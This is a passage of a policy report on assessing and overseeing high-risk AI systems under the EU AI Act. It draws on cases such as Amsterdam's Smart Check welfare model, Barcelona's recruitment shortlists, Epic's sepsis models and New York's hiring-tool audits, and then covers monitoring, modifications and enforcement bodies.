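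The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected, and the city dropped some variables in response, including age. The city went ahead even after the committee asked it in March 2022 to stop altogether. The committee argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

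The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. As its measure of fairness, the city chose the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the original model by nationality:

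| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those without errors who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of those flagged who had no errors | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against people without Dutch nationality by the city's measure, but against Dutch people by the measure in the last row. The two measures gave opposite results because the groups differed in how often their applications contained errors. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

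The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the opposite for cases that had not deserved investigation. By the city's measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city also reported that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

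The correction worsened some disparities that the city's chosen measure didn't capture. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flagged people who had no errors grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that difference grew too. A city spokesperson said the bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), which is based on simulations, warns of the same problem and recommends checking each group's error rates before and after reweighting, because parity metrics and overall accuracy don't show the harm.

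### What the live pilot found

In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model to screen nearly 1,600 real applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's register entry announced it for April to July.) The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more. It was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation, and its bias had changed direction.

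| | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| Original model, in tests | Men, people without Dutch nationality, people with non-Western nationalities |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men, full-time parents; almost no gap between Western and non-Western nationalities |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%), Dutch nationals |

In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. Its manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to test for about another year, but accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. Groot Wassink later told the council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

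After stopping the model, the city went back to caseworkers who had their own biases, so the process was still not fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that going back was also a decision. That is a fair point, though a model applies the same error to everyone, while caseworkers' errors may vary from person to person.

The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use. But it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. Both claims are based on the tests before the pilot, and the entry does not mention that the pilot contradicted them.

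### Why the tests did not predict the pilot

The clearest failure was that test conditions did not resemble conditions of use. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the score at which the model flagged an application was probably too low for the pilot. The city could have flagged fewer people by raising it, but that would not have explained why the bias reversed.

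The evidence may have been too limited to support conclusions about bias in either direction. In an invented example, if half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the 800 women and 72 of the 800 men, women would have been 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, as in the pilot. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −1 to 5, so it could easily have arisen by chance. The real counts may give a clearer answer. But the city's decision to stop was reasonable in either case, because it had promised a fair model and could not show that the model was fair.

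The training labels were another weakness because they came from past investigations by the city's own staff, and the city admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation was partly subjective. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. This overlap could be a coincidence, or part of the pattern could come from which people apply or how investigators judge them.

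The requirements were flawed because nobody had asked whether the model treated parents fairly, so even perfect tests of gender and nationality would have missed the problem. The mix of applicants might also have changed between 2022 and 2023, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Published accounts disagree on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each one alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If that is right, the comparison with caseworkers rests on older figures and is less reliable. Data protection law also prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports depended on the city to run its tests. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

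Smart Check comes closest of these cases to what the AI Act requires. The city was both provider and deployer, and it voluntarily did much of what the Act will require, including bias tests, documentation and an assessment of the effects on people's rights. Article 27 would not have required the pilot, the step that revealed the problems.

### Equal totals in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, helps employers find staff. Its analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send employers a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of this recruitment process, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

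Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An assessor who looked only at these totals would have found nothing wrong. The shortlists for different kinds of job give another picture:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
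| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |

The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, analysts may have filtered them out, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the data. The platform let analysts filter by age and sex, but there is no record of when they did so.

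The data don't include candidates' qualifications, so the audit can't show that the gaps were discriminatory. It also can't separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates. Galdón-Clavell works for the auditing company Eticas and recommends continuous evaluation, which such companies could sell. Even so, the figures on full-time jobs support looking beyond totals.

Barcelona Activa could not compare these results with TalentClue's own tests, because the vendor had not shared any fairness evaluation results or explained how its ranking worked. Under the AI Act, the provider of such a tool would at least have to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The city with the ranking tool should record who appears on each list, by type of job, or it will not be able to repeat this analysis.

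### Comparing the cases

| Case | Documented before use | Measured in use | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices | Often no clinical study | More recalls without a reported study | Too little evidence before sale, though other causes are possible |
| Epic's first sepsis model | AUROC 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 on average | Poor labels, and hospitals unlike the test sites |
| Epic's second sepsis model | AUROC 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 | Better method and adjustment to each hospital |
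| Epic's Deterioration Index | AUROC 0.80 | 0.79 on average, 0.63 to 0.85 by site | The average held up, but hospitals differ |
| Smart Check | Small nationality gap, better accuracy than caseworkers | Reversed bias, little or no gain in accuracy | Training cases unlike real applicants, weak labels and unexamined groups |
| Barcelona Activa | No vendor results available | Equal totals, unequal shortlists | A total that hides differences between jobs |

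Outside approval does not clearly distinguish the systems that succeeded from those that failed. Epic reported its own results from three sites for each of its two sepsis models, but only the second model's figures held up. Smart Check failed in its pilot even though Deloitte had approved it. Adjusting or testing a system where it will be used seems to matter more. The sepsis model that held up had been adjusted to each hospital, and Amsterdam discovered the problem with Smart Check by running it on the city's own applicants. This pattern is plausible, but there are too few cases to establish it.

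The cases also can't be ranked, because their measures differ too much. An AUROC shows how well a model sorts patients by risk, a recall shows that a manufacturer acted on a fault, and a shortlisting ratio shows how a whole process treated two groups. Epic's second sepsis model would look much less successful if its documentation had promised few false alarms.

### The systems nobody studied

These cases are not a random sample of AI systems in use. Testing a sepsis model takes data, statisticians and time, which large academic hospitals are more likely to have. Researchers at the University of Michigan produced two of the three studies of Epic's first model in the review by Patel and colleagues, and contributed to the 2026 study of the second model. The review also excluded work not published in peer-reviewed journals.

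Publication bias could make these systems look either worse or better than they are. Journals may prefer a paper that shows a well-known product failing to one that confirms the vendor's claims. But a hospital that finds a model useless may switch it off without publishing the finding, and vendors have little reason to publish bad results.

Testing and openness affect which public systems become known as failures. Amsterdam's failure is well documented partly because the city tested more than others did. It also handed over its code and documents as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked. Rotterdam told the same reporters that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

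Researchers know how many medical devices the FDA has cleared but not how many patients each one has assessed, so they can't calculate errors per patient. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using its second sepsis model. The 2026 study covered nine of those hospitals. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

A few published evaluations are weak evidence of the overall failure rate. Suppose 200 cities use ranking tools and five publish evaluations, four of which report a failure. The failure rate among the published cases is 80 per cent, but the rate among all 200 cities could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if every tool without a published evaluation works, to 99.5 per cent, if none of them does.

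The EU database could help with this once the high-risk rules apply. Providers must register systems with Annex III uses, and public bodies must register their use of them. A researcher could then draw a random sample of cities that rank applicants and ask each one for its results, including cities that have not published any. Private employers such as the logistics firm do not have to register their use, so their results would still be missing.

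## How changes after approval affect an assessment

A tool can pass a good local test, work well for a year and then get worse. Suppose the city, which rejected the ranking tool for care jobs, tests version 3.1 on old applications for office jobs, is satisfied with the result and starts using the tool for those jobs. The test remains a guide to the tool's performance only while the tool and its setting stay much the same.

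| What changes | Example | How the Act treats it |
|---|---|---|
| The system, through retraining | The provider retrains the tool on the past year's applications | No new assessment if the provider planned the change in the original one, or if it doesn't affect compliance |
| The system, through a new underlying model | The provider replaces the language model inside the tool | Probably a substantial modification, unless planned |
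| The system, through new settings | The city changes how much weight experience gets | Depends on whether the original assessment covered those settings |
| The applicants | A job site introduces one-click applications | Not a modification, so only monitoring would reveal the effect |
| The workflow | Recruiters read the top 50 files instead of the top 100 | Usually not a modification, so only monitoring would reveal the effect |
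| The purpose | The city adapts the tool to rank its own staff for promotion | Probably a substantial modification, which makes the city the provider |

### What counts as a substantial modification

A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment if it is substantially modified after sale. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The new assessment is required even if the current deployer continues to use the system, according to the text of Article 43 on the European Commission's help site.

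The word "affects" in the definition is hard to apply. Recital 128 is stricter than the definition because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A provider often can't tell whether a change has affected compliance until it has repeated the tests, and the Act gives no figure for how far accuracy may change. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at the European Commission's AI Office, lists this among the basic questions that still need settling. The office was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026.

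*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, discusses this in the most detail. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave the series support or input, and such companies have an interest in a lenient rule. The paper points out that a new assessment can build on the earlier one, since the Commission's general guide to EU product rules doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests for aspects that the change doesn't affect. The ranking tool's provider itself also decides whether a change is substantial and carries out any new assessment.

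### Retraining, new models and new settings

Planned changes can avoid a new assessment in two ways. For any system, a change is not a "substantial modification" if the provider planned it in the original assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43 also excludes changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A provider that expects to retrain its tool every year should therefore document this at the start, with limits on how far the results may shift.

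CERRE warns that retraining a system can change how well it performs for different demographic groups, even when the new data is of the same kind as the old. Retraining can also entrench the system's own mistakes. If recruiters read only the applications a tool recommends, the other applicants can't be recorded in the new training data as worth inviting. Article 15 requires providers to limit such feedback loops in systems that keep learning.

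Replacing the underlying language model is a bigger change, and overall results may not show its effect. Suppose the old and new models each find 192 of 300 qualified people in a test, but the new model misses 30 people the old one found and finds 30 others instead. Recall is the same, but 60 people get a different result. If another company supplies the model, the provider may also have little control over when it is replaced. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, added AI models to the components for which the provider and its supplier must agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. It doesn't mention advance notice of a new version, so the provider should put that in the contract.

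Changes to settings are easy to overlook because they don't alter the code or the training data. If the city lowers the cut-off score through a menu in the tool, the list gets longer and probably less reliable. A sensible reading is that a setting counts as planned if the provider tested the tool across the range that the menu allows. If the provider tested only the default settings, its assessment does not cover the city's lower cut-off.

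Small updates can add up too. If a provider allows recall, the share of qualified applicants the system finds, to fall by up to two percentage points with each update, five updates could take it from 80 to 70 per cent without any of them breaking the limit. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessment of a series of small updates, but worries about the burden. Comparing every version with the one the provider originally assessed would be less burdensome.

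An update to one system can affect another that has not changed. In CERRE's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how readily it raises alarms on the ward. If the first provider recalibrates its score under a documented plan, the change is probably not substantial, but the alarms may become less reliable. An update could affect the ranking tool in the same way if another company's software extracts the text from CVs.

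### Tools already on the market

The provider of a tool first sold before 2 December 2027 has a reason not to improve it, because a significant design change would bring it under the high-risk rules. The amended Article 111 refers to "significant changes in their designs" rather than substantial modifications, and doesn't define the phrase. The two may differ, since a new purpose can be a substantial modification even if the design stays the same. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, treats them as equivalent.

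It is also unclear whether yearly retraining changes a tool's design. If it doesn't, the logistics firm could eventually use a tool that the provider has retrained ten times but never assessed under the Act. The exemption covers nearly the whole regulation, so the provider would not have to monitor the tool or report incidents either. For the city, the exemption ends in August 2030.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

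A deployer that changes a system's purpose can become its provider under either of two rules in Article 25. The first applies to a system that is already high-risk. CERRE describes a retailer that buys a tool for screening applicants, reconfigures it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds video analysis. This is probably a substantial modification, which makes the retailer the provider of the modified tool. The second rule applies when a deployer gives a high-risk purpose to a system that didn't have one, like the logistics firm's general chatbot in the earlier example. It can apply even if the deployer hasn't changed any code.

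The new provider takes over the duties for the system, including the conformity assessment. The original provider must help. The Omnibus specifies that this includes, where relevant, supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. A provider that doesn't help can now be fined. But a provider that has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk doesn't have to help, so the logistics firm might get nothing from the chatbot's maker.

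CERRE also considers a personnel office whose staff rank applicants themselves but use a general-purpose AI assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this use makes the employer a provider. A strict reading would give provider duties to very many employers, while a lenient one might exempt a comparison that in practice decides who gets an interview.

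The legal effect of extending a tool to new jobs is similarly uncertain. If the provider specified office jobs and the city starts using the tool to rank care workers, the city is departing from the intended purpose, but both uses are recruitment and the city hasn't altered the software. Either way, good results for office jobs are poor evidence that the tool works for care jobs, as the city's own test showed.

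### Changes that only monitoring would reveal

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from Epic's first sepsis model. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model was raising false alarms. Nobody had modified the model, so a rule about modifications would not have helped.

Changes in workflow can do as much damage. In the earlier example, recruiters who also searched the files outside the tool's list invited 78 per cent of qualified applicants. If they stop searching those files, the share falls to 63 per cent with the same tool and the same applicants. CERRE lists changes to human oversight among those that can affect compliance, but a recruiter who reads fewer files because a colleague has left is unlikely to check first whether doing so affects compliance.

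The Act relies on the provider and the deployer to notice such changes. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to evaluate whether it still complies. The data "may be provided by deployers", but the article doesn't oblige deployers to supply them. The provider should therefore agree with the city in advance on which results the city will share.

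Every provider must include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for recruitment tools apply. Providers can now adapt the plan to their own organisation, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans.

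Article 26 requires the city to monitor the tool according to the instructions for use. If the city identifies a risk, it must inform those concerned and suspend use, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). These duties depend on the instructions being specific. An instruction to "monitor performance regularly" would not specify how many files a personnel office should re-read or what result should worry it.

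### Serious incidents and logs

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. For a ranking tool, the most likely case is discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

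Under the Commission's draft guidance, an indirect causal link between an AI system and a serious incident is enough to require a report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. A recruiter's final decision would therefore not necessarily excuse the provider from reporting. If the provider doesn't answer the city within 24 hours, the city must take over the reporting, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains.

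Incident reports work best for visible harm. If a tool overlooks slightly more people each month, every rejection looks ordinary, and there may never be an incident to report.

The automatic logs that Article 12 requires can help reconstruct what happened. They must cover events relevant to monitoring and to identifying risks and substantial modifications. The article doesn't specify which fields a recruitment tool must log, so the city should ask for at least the version, the settings, each score and the recruiter's decision. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An employer may not know until later whether a new employee does the job well, so it could delete the logs before it can use them.

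### How many decisions to check

Suppose the tool's error rate rises from 5 per cent of applicants to 8 per cent. Each month the city re-reads a random sample and counts the errors. It raises an alarm if, at the old rate, chance would produce at least that many errors less than 5 per cent of the time (a one-sided 5 per cent test).

| Decisions checked | Errors that raise an alarm | Chance of detecting the rise, normal approximation | Exact chance |
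|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 or more | 60% | 54% |
| 500 | 34 or more | 87% | 86% |

With 200 decisions, the city would miss the rise in any given month almost half the time, but would miss it three months in a row only about 10 per cent of the time. If nothing had changed, the check would still raise at least one false alarm in about 42 per cent of years.

The bigger problem is the amount of work. If the city receives 2,400 applications for office jobs a year, or 200 a month, a monthly check of 200 means re-reading every file, and the tool would save the recruiters no time. The provider could instead pool decisions from many customers, but this can hide a failure at one of them. Suppose it checks 50 decisions from each of ten customers, and one customer's error rate jumps from 5 to 20 per cent. A test on all 500 decisions would detect the jump about 42 per cent of the time, compared with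 about 95 per cent for a test on that customer's 50 alone. But testing each customer separately produces more false alarms, so the provider needs staff to follow them up.

### Late answers and misleading inputs

These calculations assume that somebody knows the right answer for every decision. If the city learns the right answer for only half of its 200 decisions, the chance of detecting the rise falls to about 28 per cent. The missing half is also unlikely to be a random sample, which is the problem of selective labels again. For example, the city may re-read rejected files only when applicants complain.

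Delay adds to the problem. If the city needs six months to judge a new employee, it learns in July how the tool performed in January. By then the city may have used the tool, possibly a newer version, to rank another 1,200 people.

Many companies therefore monitor what goes into the system, since they can do so immediately. They might compare the length of CVs, the applicants' ages or the share with foreign diplomas with the figures in the original test. In mathematical terms, with *x* for the contents of a file and *y* for whether the person is qualified:

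- *P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*)

Monitoring inputs can reveal a change in *P*(*x*), the mix of files, but not in *P*(*y* | *x*), the chance that a person with a given file is qualified. If the city moves its services online and office staff now need different skills, the same people may apply with the same CVs while the tool's rankings become much worse. A new CV template could change the inputs a lot but barely affect the quality of the rankings.

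Monitoring outputs can also miss problems. If the tool always recommends the top 100 of 400, it will recommend 25 per cent whether the ranking is excellent or random. Input and output checks still help the city decide when to look more closely, but it also needs people to judge a random sample of files without seeing the scores.

### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, US law has let medical device manufacturers seek approval for future changes by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

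A comparable plan for the ranking tool might allow retraining every three months, but only for the same purpose and on the same kinds of data. Each version would have to find at least 78 per cent of qualified applicants in a fresh sample. It would also have to find qualified applicants with long employment gaps at no less than nine-tenths of the rate for other qualified applicants. The provider would not release a version that failed either test.

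Such plans let a provider correct faults quickly. If a rule made every update expensive, the provider would have a reason to leave faults in place. The plans also commit the provider to a test before it knows the result. CERRE argues similarly for keeping routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification.

The main objection is that the reviewer approves a method without seeing the versions it will produce. An inadequate version can pass by luck. If a provider tries 20 such versions and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. A vague plan is worse, because a statement such as "we will adopt newer models as appropriate" would permit almost anything.

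The AI Act already accepts planned changes, but the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. A notified body could do the same for biometric systems and some regulated products. For the ranking tool, the provider writes the plan, sets the limits and decides whether each version meets them. Advance approval makes sense for high-risk AI where an independent body reviews the plan and people agree on how to measure success. Recruitment currently has neither, so the city should ask to see the plan before buying the tool and re-test each major version on the city's own files.

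## How assessments are checked, and by whom

The second premise behind the provider's declaration is that the evidence is true and sufficient. For a hiring tool, the provider runs the tests, writes the file and signs the declaration, and the city writes its own fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Unless someone else checks these documents, the premise depends on the honesty and skill of the people who wrote them.

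### Four depths of checking

A check of the city's file can go to any of four depths:

1. **Existence:** the checker confirms that the city has a FRIA.
2. **Completeness:** the checker confirms that the FRIA covers everything Article 27 requires.
3. **Reasoning:** the checker judges whether the conclusions follow. If the city relies on recruiters to correct the ranking but gives them 30 seconds per file, a low risk rating doesn't follow.
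4. **Repetition:** the checker runs the tests again and compares the results.

A clerk can check that an assessment exists in a minute. Repeating its tests requires the tool, suitable data and someone able to use both, and it can't replace checking the reasoning. If the provider tested only office jobs, an authority might repeat the test and get the same 80 per cent recall, but the provider's claim about care workers would still be unsupported.

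Documents can look thorough but contain little information. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tested software that reads a system's documentation and drafts the AI Act's requirements for that system. In one of the two test cases, an open-source tool that ranks résumés, the software found only six of the 44 facts it looked for, but still produced 126 requirements. Five experts rated a sample from both cases, and a majority judged nearly all of it correct and specific to the system. Some of the missing facts concerned banned practices, which a hiring tool's documentation would be unlikely to mention, and the tool's makers had not written their files for the Act. Even so, a checker who looked only for complete, well-referenced text could have approved a file based on six facts.

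### What authorities can examine

Market surveillance authorities can reach all four depths. Under Article 74, providers must give them full access to whatever documentation and training, validation and testing data the authorities need. The European Commission's *Article 74* page notes that they can exercise powers remotely. General EU product law lets them inspect premises unannounced and obtain samples under a cover identity. An authority could presumably open an account with the ranking tool as an invented employer and upload its own CVs, so the provider would not know which customer was testing it.

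Access to source code is more restricted. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the two conditions: the authority must need the code to assess conformity, and it must have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The authority may not learn much from the code, because a machine-learning tool's rankings depend on parameters learned in training. Article 74 doesn't mention parameters, although an authority could argue that its general power to demand technical information covers them.

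The Act allows authorities to use these powers but sets no minimum number of systems that they must test. An authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk, so this duty depends on somebody supplying that reason.

Article 77 gives a role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Since the Omnibus, these bodies request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws. If the documents don't show whether someone has breached fundamental rights law, the bodies can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. An equality body can therefore reach the fourth depth, but only through another authority that may be slow or may not yet exist.

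### What the public can see

Articles 49 and 71 govern the EU database of Annex III systems. The provider's entry includes the system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the declaration of conformity, and the instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, so a rejected applicant or a journalist should be able to look it up. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a section that the public can't see.

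Nobody has to approve an entry before it appears. The entry omits test reports and the bias profile, and the city adds only a summary of its FRIA. Readers can therefore confirm that the documents exist but can rarely judge the reasoning in them. Napolitano points out that finding discrimination will still depend on someone taking the initiative. A campaign group exposed discrimination in Facebook's job advertisements, and a credit-scoring case against the German company SCHUFA reached the Court of Justice because a person refused credit challenged the decision.

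The market surveillance authority receives more than the public does, because the city must send it the completed FRIA template. A clerk or a program can check the template for empty fields. The authority can also examine the reasoning, but Article 27 doesn't require it to.

### Complaints and explanations

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. In *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the European Commission expects complaints to be "an essential contribution" to enforcement. The authority must take them into account, but the article gives the complainant no right to a decision or to news of the outcome. Data protection law is stronger because it lets complainants go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

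If the ranking tool's provider had also developed the general-purpose model inside it, the complaint would go to the Commission's AI Office instead. The office opened a public complaint tool in August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Article 86 covers decisions based on most kinds of Annex III system. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies to the logistics firm as well as the city. An applicant might learn that the tool gave her a score of 41 and that recruiters read only files above 60. She would not learn whether people with gaps in their CVs generally score lower, but a union could collect explanations from a few hundred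 applicants and look for a pattern.

Articles 85 and 86 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, as the Omnibus did not postpone them. But Article 6, which makes a hiring tool high-risk, doesn't apply until December 2027, so applicants probably can't use Article 86 before then. They probably can't use it against an exempt older tool either.

| Mechanism | Depth it reaches routinely | Depth it can reach |
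|---|---|---|
| Public database | Existence | Reasoning, for the few facts in the entry |
| FRIA notification | Existence | Reasoning, if the authority reads the template closely |
| Complaint | None by itself | Repetition, if the authority investigates |
| Explanation | Reasoning behind one decision | The same |
| Fundamental rights body | None until it asks for documents | Repetition, through the market surveillance authority |
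| Market surveillance authority | Whatever it chooses | Repetition |

### Which authorities exist

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies. The European Commission's *Article 70* page gives the same deadline for publishing contact details. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states with both authorities on 17 June 2026. Another twelve had appointed one or had a proposal, and six had appointed neither. All 27 had named their fundamental rights bodies, so in some countries an equality body has the right to request documents, but the government has not yet created the authority that would provide them.

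The situation had improved only partly by the autumn. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), reports that the Commission's contact list of 7 September still showed several states without an authority and more waiting for final approval. Even the favourable entries can be uncertain. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine because of a law in force since August 2025, but *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported a year later that Denmark had not yet designated its national supervisor. The law may cover only parts of the Act.

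The states also set up their authorities differently. Cyprus gave all the tasks to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. These bodies may know their own sectors better, but each would need someone who can test a model. Hungary appointed a government minister. The Act requires authorities to act independently, which is hard for a minister who has to judge a ranking tool used by the government's own offices.

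### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For each group, the auditor divides its selection or scoring rate by the highest group's rate, but the law sets no minimum for this ratio.

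For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, under 5 per cent in each case. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that test. An employer that has posted nothing might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

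Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them and published no audit. Public audits therefore can't show how hiring tools in New York perform in general.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

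The New York State Comptroller's office then examined the city's enforcement and published *Enforcement of Local Law 144* in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's information line with test complaints, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

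Two complaints are weak evidence that applicants were treated fairly. Most rejected applicants don't know that a tool ranked them, and those who suspect it can't compare their score with anyone else's. The AI Act avoids one of New York's mistakes, since it doesn't exempt a ranking tool just because a recruiter can override it, but it relies on complaints in much the same way.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

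In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. The factories used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement with the state regulator over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to the new system, which made four changes:

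- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- **Pay:** auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, set higher than most plants had been paying.
- **Back-checks:** independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, part of the pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks.

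Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so the auditors apparently knew what reading a plant needed to pass. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the largest reductions were at the worst polluters.

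This is unusually good evidence because the researchers assigned plants to the new system at random. The trial shows that independent auditors can produce worthless reports if the companies they audit choose and pay them, and that better reports can change what companies do. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the common pool might get a smaller effect.

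Some of the design, such as the repeat check, should work even better for AI. A second technician in Gujarat has to measure smoke on another day, when the factory may be burning something else. An authority can run the same version of the ranking tool on the same files, if the provider has kept that version and its settings.

Other parts of the Gujarat system may not transfer to AI. Gujarat had a legal limit and an agreed way to measure pollution, whereas an auditor of the ranking tool could report every number correctly and still help the provider by choosing equal error rates instead of equal selection rates as the fairness metric. A back-check would confirm the numbers without revealing that the choice of metric favoured the provider. Gujarat also had an established audit market, while qualified AI auditors are scarce. Factories had a reason to respond, because the regulator could impose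 heavy penalties, including closure, on the worst polluters.

### Published assessments in Canada

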